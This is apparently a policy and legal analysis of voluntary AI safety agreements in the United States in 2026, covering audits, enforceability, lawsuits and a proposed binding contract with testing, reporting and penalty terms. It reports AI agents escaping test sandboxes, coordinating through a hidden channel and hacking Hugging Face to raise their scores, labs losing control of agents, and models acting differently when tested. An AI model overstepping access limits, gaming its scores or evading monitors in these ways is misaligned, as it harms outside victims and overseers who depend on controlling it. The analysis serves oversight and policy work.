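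The steps are also in an awkward order, because companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. Some may ask their new auditor to help write those standards, which would make sensible use of its expertise but leave it judging its own work. Each company also sets its own internal standards, so six companies could pass six audits that tested different things. The accord commits the signatories to meet regularly and establish shared standards and best practices, which might eventually solve this problem. But agreeing on standards could raise the same antitrust questions that the carmakers faced in 2019. Ferguson's place on the Force makes an investigation less likely, but it does not give the companies legal immunity.

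### Who counts as an independent auditor?

With the hiring deadline only weeks away, the accord's biggest gap was that it did not define a qualified or independent auditor. Each company chooses and presumably pays its own. It could hire a consultancy that it pays much more for other work, or a small research group that needs early access to its models for the group's own studies. Either might do an honest job, but both would have a reason to be lenient.

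The accord also does not list the skills an auditor needs. A large accounting firm knows how to check whether an organisation follows its own procedures but may know little about how a model could deceive its testers. The opposite may be true of a specialist AI evaluator. A company could therefore choose whichever kind of auditor was less likely to find its particular weaknesses.

Financial auditing had the same conflict of interest, and reducing it took a law. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It required the auditors of public companies to register with an oversight board that would inspect their work, barred them from selling certain other services to the companies they audited, and put independent directors in charge of hiring them. Companies still paid for their own audits but had less control over the auditors.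 The accord gives the board committee the auditor's reports but does not put the committee in charge of choosing the auditor.

One prominent critic who raised the problem sells audits and would benefit from rules that made companies buy more thorough ones. That is a reason to be careful about the critic's preferred solution, but it has little bearing on whether the gap exists, which anyone can check by reading a one-page document.

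Signatories and officials have defended the accord mostly in general terms. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg's argument depends on the audits being credible. If the public cannot tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, a company gains no extra trust by hiring the strict one. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

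A better defence is that AI auditing is too new to define well. Few organisations have audited a frontier developer's controls, and strict criteria in September 2026 might have excluded some of the people best able to do it. Letting companies begin with different auditors could also show which methods work. This is a reasonable case for leaving qualifications open for a year or so, but a weaker one for leaving out disclosure. The accord could have required each company to name its auditor, state what else it pays that auditor for and publish a summary of the findings, all without defining the ideal auditor.

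## Can anyone enforce these agreements, and do they survive a change of government?

If a company that signed the 2026 accord fails to hire an auditor by December 31, probably nobody can take it to court for that failure alone. The same is true of most promises in the 2023 commitments. The clearest exception among the AI deals is OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, which the state's attorney general can enforce in court. A company can face legal action over its other voluntary promises, but usually only if it misleads customers or investors about whether it is keeping them.

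### When a promise becomes a contract

Besides an offer and an acceptance, American courts generally look for three things before they enforce an agreement as a contract:

- consideration, meaning that each side gives something up or promises to
- terms definite enough for a judge to recognise a breach
- an intention to be legally bound, which courts judge from the parties' words and conduct.

A contract with the federal government also requires an official with the authority to make it. A local agent of the government's crop insurer wrongly told Idaho farmers that their policy covered their wheat crop. They lost the crop, and in 1947 the Supreme Court ruled against them. An AI company that relies on an informal assurance from a White House adviser takes a similar risk.

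The 2023 commitments fail most of these tests. The White House gave up nothing in return for the companies' promises, much of the wording is too vague for a judge to apply, and both sides called the commitments voluntary. The 2026 accord has the same problems. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no way to enforce it. The dates the companies accepted in December make some terms more definite, but they do not show that the companies meant to be legally bound.

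A government could argue that it gave something up by holding back from regulating. Giving up a legal right can count as consideration, but Trump did not publicly offer to hold back in exchange for signatures, and he could not have promised that Congress would pass no law.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan made this argument against General Motors, which had received local tax breaks for its Willow Run factory while telling officials that its investment would preserve jobs. When the company decided to move the work to Texas, a judge ordered it to stay. An appeals court overturned the order in 1993 because it considered the company's statements "hyperbole and puffery", not a promise. A government that gave an AI company only a signing ceremony, with no tax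 breaks or other money, would have an even weaker case.

A signed agreement with one company, such as California's settlements with carmakers or its deal with OpenAI, can pass all the tests because each side gives up something in return for specific terms.

CAISI's testing agreements are harder to classify. A developer gives access to its models and receives the evaluators' findings, which looks like an exchange. But the original 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, and nothing NIST has published about the newer ones suggests that either side wanted a court to enforce them.

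Anthropic's four commitments of June 30, 2026 are also a close case. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on the same day, which could count as consideration if the company made its promises in return. But Anthropic did not describe the commitments as part of a bargain. A judge would also have little basis for deciding whether the company had kept a promise to provide a "significant" amount of computing power.

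### What a court could order

The usual remedy for breaking a contract is damages, which pay the other side for what it lost. This works badly when the loss is a higher risk of an accident.

Suppose a developer skips a test it promised a government it would run. The test would have cut the probability of a $10 billion accident from 3 percent to 2 percent, so skipping it costs society $100 million on average. If no accident happens, the government has no loss to show a judge. If one does happen, there is a two-in-three chance that it would have happened even with the test, so the government cannot prove that the breach probably caused it. Most victims would also be members of the public, who did not sign the contract.

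The two sides can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for each breach. Courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a punishment.

A judge can also order a company to do what it promised, as California asked a court to do with the truck makers. Judges use this remedy when money would not make up for the breach, which is often true of safety promises. But they are reluctant to supervise complicated work. An order to give CAISI access to a model for 30 days would be easy to write and check, but an order to make a model behave as intended would not. A court order also cannot bring back an open-weight model that a developer has already released.

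People who did not sign a contract usually cannot enforce it, even if it exists to protect them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county accused drug companies of charging its clinics more than they had agreed with the federal government. The Supreme Court held that the county could not enforce the agreements, because they only recorded duties under a statute that gave clinics no right to sue. An AI agreement without a statute behind it would raise a somewhat different question, but courts rarely let members of the public enforce a government contract unless its wording clearly gives them that right.

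### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements deceive consumers, whether or not those statements form a contract. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to identify a particular consumer who relied on it.

This law covers promises about security, as the FTC's case against the hotel group Wyndham showed. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, although its website had promised reasonable protection for customers' data. The FTC sued, and in 2014 a federal judge refused to dismiss its claim that the promise was deceptive. An appeals court confirmed the next year that poor security could also be an unfair business practice. Wyndham then settled without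 a fine and agreed to a security programme with yearly audits for 20 years.

An AI company could face a similar case if it told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when nobody had. But most of the promises in the AI deals would be harder to use:

- **Customers may not care about the promise.** Few people choose a chatbot because its developer told the White House that it would guard against insider threats.
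- **The wording is often vague.** A customer can't easily be misled about whether a company is "prioritising" research.
- **A company can usually change its policy openly.** When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, it announced the change, so customers who signed up later could not say that it had deceived them.

The FTC's remedies are also limited. A company that breaks the law for the first time usually receives an order governing its conduct, and is fined only if it breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. In 2021, the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of going directly to court to get money back for consumers. In 2018, an appeals court threw out an FTC order because it told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" security programme without saying what that meant. An order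 to develop AI "safely" would probably fail for the same reason.

The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On October 14, it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he knows what the companies have promised. But he may be reluctant to expose the failure of a deal that his own administration negotiated. Duball noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

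### What the states can do

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer-protection laws and do not answer to the president. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state can seek a court order and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. A violation can count as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

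Florida's claim is about advertising, not promises to a government, but the case may have done more to slow a developer than any of the voluntary deals. In September, the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, a company spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November. OpenAI faced other pressures at the time, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason for the pause.

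California's attorney general has a more direct way to enforce part of the Seoul commitments. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, companies still write their own frameworks and can revise them if they publish and explain the changes. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the act also did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

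### Misleading investors

Selling shares to the public creates another risk for a company that exaggerates its safety work. The company must first file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business and risks. If an important statement in that document is false, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally must prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result.

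Anthropic has been going public and filed an amended registration statement on November 10, 2026. A federal law that protects many company predictions does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to be especially careful about what it promises in its offering.

Courts treat broad ideals differently from factual claims. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code, investors argued that the code had misled them. An appeals court rejected their case in 2017 because such a code expresses a company's hopes rather than existing facts. Courts would probably treat many promises in the 2026 accord the same way.

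Investors in the coal company Massey Energy had more success when they sued over its boasts about safety, made before an explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people in 2010. A judge allowed the suit to go ahead, and the investors later settled for $265 million. An AI developer's statement that "our auditor found no serious weaknesses" is a similar claim, because it is either true or false.

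A company can protect itself by warning investors about risks. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reported, and of harm from models that act autonomously. But a warning can mislead if the problem has already happened. In 2021, an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, because its filings presented security failures as a possibility when the company already knew about a flaw in its Google+ social network. Investors could make the same argument against an AI company that discovered an escape from a test environment but still described such escapes as hypothetical.

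But securities law is a poor substitute for an enforceable safety promise. It compensates shareholders rather than people harmed by a model. A company can also reduce its legal risk by saying less about safety, while most voluntary agreements are meant to get companies to say more.

### The private lawsuits of 2026

On September 29, 2026, the day the six companies signed the accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. LASST wants a judge to bar the company and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hoped a court order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

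In its suit against OpenAI, LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel during hacking tests, and that about 700 of them joined the attack to get data that would improve their scores. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had run the tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

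The case depends on three California laws. The state's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. A newer law stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The Unfair Competition Law lets private groups ask a court to stop illegal or unfair business practices, but does not give them damages.

LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that staff or officers either knew about the access or were willfully blind to it. OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards supports that allegation but does not prove that anyone expected the agents to attack an outside company.

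LASST must also show that it lost money or property, because it is suing on its own behalf and Hugging Face is not a party. It says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but only for costs a group incurs in pursuing its existing mission, not in preparing a lawsuit.

The second case is much broader. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community.

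The nonprofits object to five practices: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other computers, or that can escape control. Hacking is already illegal, so the objection to it has the firmest legal basis. No statute specifically bans building very intelligent AI, and a judge may think Congress or the state legislature should decide whether to stop an entire industry.

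Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A warning that protects a company from its shareholders can therefore help other people who sue it. The defendants had not responded in court by November 13.

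Neither suit asks a court to enforce a voluntary promise. LASST comes closest when it cites a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. It argues from the letter that OpenAI expects others to pay for the harm OpenAI causes.

Voluntary promises could still become evidence in later cases. If a signatory's model hacks someone's system in 2027, the victim could cite the accord's clause on hacking to argue that the company had recognised the danger and thought it could reasonably prevent it. That would not make the accord a contract, but it might help to prove negligence (failing to take reasonable care).

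In September, another private suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of violating antitrust law by agreeing to slow down AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case centres on the interests of paying subscribers. If the suit succeeds, companies will have a strong reason not to promise each other restraint, even at the government's request.

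### When the government changes

A president's deal does not bind Congress, which can pass a law that replaces, contradicts or ignores it. That could happen fairly soon, because Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and have stressed the need to regulate AI. The next president will not have to continue the accord either, and could disband the Super Intelligence Force as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's AI policies.

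Non-binding agreements sometimes survive a change of government because both sides still find them useful, as the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did. The 2023 commitments remained in place formally but not in practice.

A binding government contract is harder to abandon, as *United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows. During a banking crisis in the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill toward their required capital. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized some of the banks for having too little capital. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

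*Winstar* made the government pay for breaking its promise but left Congress free to change the law. The 1989 law targeted the treatment that regulators had promised. If a new law applies to everyone and affects a contract only incidentally, the government may owe nothing.

Suppose a binding contract limited government testing of a company's models to 30 days, and Congress then required 90 days for every frontier model. The company would have to accept the longer tests. It might get damages if the contract had clearly put the risk of a new law on the government, but probably not otherwise. No such contract appears to exist, and the accord would give a company no claim.

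For the public, the risk is that a new government may not hold companies to promises made to the old one. A contract with California belongs to the state, not to the attorney general who signed it, so a successor can enforce it. But a successor can also decide not to, and courts rarely force officials to bring a case. OpenAI's agreement with California requires both sides to agree before it ends, so the company can't withdraw on its own, but a friendly official could still agree to release it.

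How long an agreement lasts depends partly on its termination clause, which sets out who can end it and how. Most federal purchasing contracts let the government end them at any time, as long as it pays for work already done. An AI testing agreement that gave both sides a similar right would be legally binding but easy to end. A notice period would at least give officials time to respond before they lost access to the models.

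A change-of-law clause sets out what happens to an agreement if the law changes. The parties can agree to renegotiate, to suspend some duties, or to continue regardless, as the truck makers promised California they would. The 2023 commitments include a loose version of such a clause, which has them last until similar regulation arrives. A better clause would name the regulation or describe how to decide whether it was similar enough. But no clause can make a promise enforceable if a higher law forbids it.

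### When the company changes

Contracts normally survive a merger, because the combined company takes over the old one's obligations. By the time Massey's investors settled their lawsuit, Alpha Natural Resources had bought the company and inherited the case. But a buyer that acquires only assets, such as model weights and chips, usually takes on only the obligations it agrees to.

An AI company's commitments may also not follow its staff to another employer. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, one of the first seven companies to make the 2023 commitments, and paid to use its models without buying the company. Microsoft had made the same commitments, so little was lost, but a company that had not made them could have hired the team without taking on any of them. Companies also reorganise. xAI signed the Seoul commitments as an independent company and is now part of SpaceX,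 and the November lawsuit names two SpaceX subsidiaries as defendants. An agreement that covers only the original signatory could leave out the part of the business that trains the next model.

A company's contracts still bind it when its managers change, but a public pledge depends much more on the people who made it, since a new chief executive may feel no obligation to keep a predecessor's word. Shareholders can also press the company to explain why it is delaying a product when no law requires the delay. American courts usually give directors wide freedom to make such decisions, but managers can answer shareholders more easily if a binding contract requires the delay.

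Competitors that never signed are the hardest problem for a company that wants to keep its promise. A company that has signed an ordinary contract can't leave just because rivals that didn't sign have made the deal less profitable. This makes the promise more reliable, but it also makes companies less willing to sign unless the contract releases them when a competitor moves ahead. Companies that make a pledge instead can decide later whether to abandon it if that happens.

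### Who could enforce each AI deal

The table covers the position in early December 2026. Courts have not tested most of these routes.

| Deal | Who could enforce it | Route | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | FTC or state attorneys general | Deception law, if a company misleads customers about keeping them | Order to stop, state fines |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's attorney general | State frontier AI law, if a large developer breaks its published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
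| CAISI testing agreements | Probably nobody | No clear intention to be legally bound | None in court |
| UK memoranda, 2025 | Nobody | Expressly not legally binding | None in court |
| OpenAI's deal with California, 2025 | California's attorney general | Contract and charity law | Order to comply |
| OpenAI's deal with Delaware, 2025 | Delaware's attorney general | Charity law | Court order protecting the nonprofit's role |
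| Federal review framework, 2026 | Nobody | Participation is voluntary | None under the framework |
| Anthropic's June 2026 commitments | Commerce Department, indirectly | New export controls, on a disputed legal basis | Restrictions on who can use its models |
| 2026 accord and December deadlines | FTC, state attorneys general or investors | Deception or securities law, if a company misstates its compliance | Order to stop, state fines, damages for investors |

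## How could an agreement be written to bind model safety practices?

A government can bind a developer by agreeing to use an existing legal power less strictly in return for specific promises. The developer then has something to lose if it breaks those promises. American officials have made such deals over charitable assets, foreign investment and consumer deception, and their experience suggests which terms an agreement on model safety would need.

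### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The two attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit held valuable charitable assets. California investigated for a year and a half before agreeing not to object to the restructuring, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, counted 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to the company's charitable mission.

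The safety terms mostly concern who makes decisions and what they may consider. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- Directors of the new for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee gets "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.
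- The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the for-profit's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, including a change of control or a weakening of its right to appoint the for-profit's directors. The state can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. But the agreement does not require any particular test, and California has no right to notice before a model's release or to a prompt report when a model escapes.

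The agreement also sets no fine. If OpenAI broke it, California could ask the San Francisco court to order compliance. A judge could easily order the company to publish a missing report, but proving that directors had thought about profits when they approved a risky test would be much harder. California promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, so a serious falsehood might let the state challenge it. A court would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring after investors had relied on it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "all of humanity", and could go to court on their behalf.

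Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for data had delayed others. Kolter said the company had not resisted. But the coalition found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

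OpenAI did meet one requirement that was easy to check. It had a year to add a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review. Nine of the 11 directors still served on both boards.

The information terms worked less well. OpenAI had promised California "timely information about its operations", yet the state had to serve a subpoena in September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware had served its own subpoena. California then sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public and obstructing the state's investigation.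 The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every incident it knew about.

The state brought the suit under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which offer civil penalties that the 2025 agreement lacks. It could sue because the attorney general had expressly kept all other legal rights when signing the agreement. In May, a coalition of more than 50 organisations had urged the attorney general to revisit the whole agreement (EyesOnOpenAI (2026)), but neither party to it can rewrite it alone.

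### National security agreements with foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, makes agreements with tougher penalties. It reviews foreign investments in American businesses, and when one creates a security risk, it can negotiate conditions instead of asking the president to block the investment. The number of these agreements roughly quadrupled in the decade to 2022, according to the GAO, Congress's auditors.

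CFIUS can use an agreement only if other laws do not adequately address the risk, the terms will resolve it, and CFIUS can verify compliance. It can inspect the company's sites and require the company to appoint a security officer, who must be available to meet officials without other company representatives present.

T-Mobile signed such an agreement in 2018, when it was merging with Sprint, because the combined company would have foreign owners. CFIUS found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly. In 2024 the company paid a $60 million penalty. The penalty was less than a tenth of one percent of its annual revenue, but the government did not have to prove the dollar value of the harm the breach did to national security.

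Another 2024 case is a warning for AI companies that rely on board committees. A company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left nobody to run the security committee that its agreement required, and the company paid $8.5 million. In a third case, the foreign buyer agreed to give up its stake in a subsidiary and pay up to $18 million.

The committee doesn't fine every company that breaks an agreement. For a first, accidental and harmless breach, it may only send a letter recording the violation. For a serious one, it can reopen a deal it had already approved, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. Enforcement also requires staff, and MLex (2026) quotes a former Treasury official who said in 2024 that the department had nearly doubled its team over several years.

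These agreements could protect a developer's model weights from a foreign shareholder, but they could not easily require safety tests for every model, because the committee can address only risks that arise from the investment.

### What Facebook's consent orders required

A consent order settles a government accusation without a trial. The company accepts rules for its future conduct, and breaking them is a new offence with its own penalties. Facebook's 2012 order with the FTC banned the company from misrepresenting users' privacy and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed an important disclosure about data sharing four months after the order became final, and it kept sharing data about users' friends with some app developers until at least June 2018.

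The $5 billion penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, a far larger share than T-Mobile's. But it came seven years after the first order, even though an outside assessor had been reviewing the company's privacy programme.

The 2019 order was much more specific:

- An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and only a supermajority of the board can remove its members.
- The assessor has to gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can remove the assessor.
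- Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter, and faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate.
- Facebook must report a breach affecting 500 or more users within 30 days.

Meta, formerly Facebook, has therefore already worked under a stricter version of the 2026 accord's four layers, but for privacy rather than model safety. The FTC's current investigation of AI companies could end in similar orders. However, the agency can bring a case only if it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, so it cannot use this method on a developer that has merely declined to sign an agreement.

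### Other powers a government could bargain with

The simplest leverage a government has is as a buyer, since it can refuse to buy a model unless the developer tests it and secures its weights. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. In 2022, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal customers.

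But purchasing terms need a link to what the government buys. Several appeals courts blocked the Biden administration from requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19 because procurement law did not clearly allow it. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health groups to adopt an official view on prostitution as a condition of funding, because that controlled their speech outside the funded programme. A contract that covered models the government never used might face both objections. A developer can also give up the sale, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

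**Land, power and computing.** Developers need large sites with electricity, and the federal government owns some. In 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres. The department can include security and testing terms in a lease if the law authorising the lease allows them. The main limit is that a developer that dislikes the terms can train its models on private land. Free time on government supercomputers would attract universities and small companies more than the largest developers, which have their own supercomputers.

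The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence, so it could require a developer to protect its weights before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad. These licences can give the government strong leverage. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. That deal raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A safety condition would be easier to defend if it addressed the risk created by the export. The licence would not cover domestic releases, and the department's power over online access to models is disputed.

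**Liability protection.** Congress could limit what developers owe after an accident if they followed an approved safety programme. It did something similar in 2002 for makers of anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the law caps the seller's liability at an agreed amount of insurance. The president can't offer AI companies this protection without a statute, because the right to sue belongs to the victims. A cap would give developers less reason to be careful about anything the programme left out.

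### A model agreement and the models it covers

Suppose the Energy Department leases a developer a site for ten years and connects it to more power each year. In return, the developer accepts safety terms for all its frontier models, and CAISI runs the tests. Releasing the power in stages would avoid a problem California had with truck makers, which left their agreement after receiving much of what it promised them.

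The first clause would cover any model that meets any of three conditions: it took more than an agreed amount of computing to train, it exceeds an agreed score on dangerous tasks, or it is more capable than the developer's best existing model. The computing limit is easy to check before training starts, but it will go out of date. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years and fall below a limit set at today's level, though the other two conditions would still cover it. The clause would also bind subsidiaries, successors and anyone who buys the weights.

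The developer's duties should begin before release, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running experimental models inside OpenAI. The developer would notify CAISI before a large training run, test the model at agreed points during training, and test it again before giving it internet access or letting staff use it for ordinary work. A major update would restart the process.

OpenAI's recent policies show why an agreement needs to be explicit about internal use. California's AI law penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write narrow ones. OpenAI published a framework to comply with that law in May 2026. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, it applies largely to models released outside the company, whereas OpenAI's older framework, which the coalition considers stronger, also covers internal use.

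### Tests, and who can delay a release

The contract would give CAISI at least 30 days with a finished model and enough computing power to test it. Today's published terms guarantee no minimum. CAISI would test the model first without safeguards and then with those planned for the public version. The developer would pay for a second evaluator from a list both sides had approved, in case CAISI lost staff or came under political pressure.

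An annex to the agreement would define failure. For hacking, a model might count as high-risk if it took control of a protected test network even once in 30 attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds one time in ten on average has about a 35 percent chance of never succeeding in ten attempts, but only about a 4 percent chance of never succeeding in 30. A high-risk model could still go on sale if testers could not find a reliable way around its safeguards within ten working days.

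If the safeguards failed, CAISI's director could delay the release in writing for 30 days, and could extend the delay once by another 30. To delay it further, the government would have to persuade a judge that the model still failed the agreed test. The developer could challenge a delay at any time before a panel of three technical experts, which would have ten days to decide. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model. These limits would make the delay easier to defend if a court decided that releasing a model was protected speech. They would also have spared Anthropic some of the uncertainty it faced in June.

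No set of tests can prove that a model is safe. Testers may not find the best way to draw out an ability, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. The contract should therefore let CAISI reopen a case when it finds new evidence after release. The contract could also require a longer test and a stricter standard for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

### Reports, security and inspections

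A developer would have 24 hours to report that a model had reached an outside system without permission or got around internal controls, or that someone had stolen weights, and 30 days to submit a fuller report. The clock would start when any employee had good reason to suspect an incident. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company disclosed the attack on July 21. The government would agree not to fine a company over facts it had reported on time, but could fine it heavily for hiding facts.

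For model weights, the contract would name an outside security standard instead of requiring "reasonable" protection, a word that caused the FTC trouble in court. It would limit how many employees could copy the weights, require a programme to detect insider threats, and fund an annual attempt by professional hackers to steal the weights. Tests of dangerous models would also need human monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on prompts to restrain them.

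CAISI could inspect the developer's offices and data centres with two days' notice, read the logs of tests and alarms, and interview staff privately. The developer would appoint a security officer whom it could not dismiss without telling CAISI why. An outside auditor would gather its own evidence to check the controls, and CAISI could reject an auditor that did other work for the developer. These rights are more specific than a promise of timely information, so a refusal would be easy to prove.

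### Penalties that are large enough

Under the contract, a first breach would bring a written warning and a deadline to fix the problem. For a second or more serious breach, the developer would pay an agreed sum. The most serious breaches would stop the next increase in power or end the lease. The government could also ask a court for an order at any stage.

The sum a developer agrees to pay for a breach is hard to set. Suppose releasing a model 30 days early is worth $10 million a day to the developer. The payment would have to exceed $300 million to deter an early release. If the breach were secret internal use, and officials had a 50% chance of discovering it, the payment would have to exceed $600 million. But courts expect an agreed sum to estimate the government's loss rather than cancel the developer's gain. The Energy Department might be able to justify only $4 million a day for emergency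 testing and warnings, or $120 million in total, which a developer could decide to pay.

Withholding power would therefore deter the developer more than the payments would. If a year's delay to the next connection would cost it $1 billion, the developer would have little reason to release the model early. The government would also have to be willing to carry out the threat, and it might be reluctant if it too wanted the data centre finished.

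### Publication, duration and new members

Both sides would publish the contract, apart from test details that could help an attacker. CAISI would publish a summary of each test result when the model was released, and record every delay and penalty. The contract would last as long as the lease and continue under a new owner or president. If Congress passed a stricter law, the developer would follow it without claiming compensation. The two sides could end the contract early only after 60 days' public notice, which would give others time to object if an official friendly to the company wanted to free it from its obligations.

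Technical terms need to change much faster than the rest of the agreement. CAISI and the developer would review the tests every six months. If they disagreed, the expert panel would decide, and the old tests would apply in the meantime. Without a firm process, safety terms can go out of date. OpenAI promised in its older framework to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months. By then, OpenAI had classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities, although the framework still lacked safeguards for that level.

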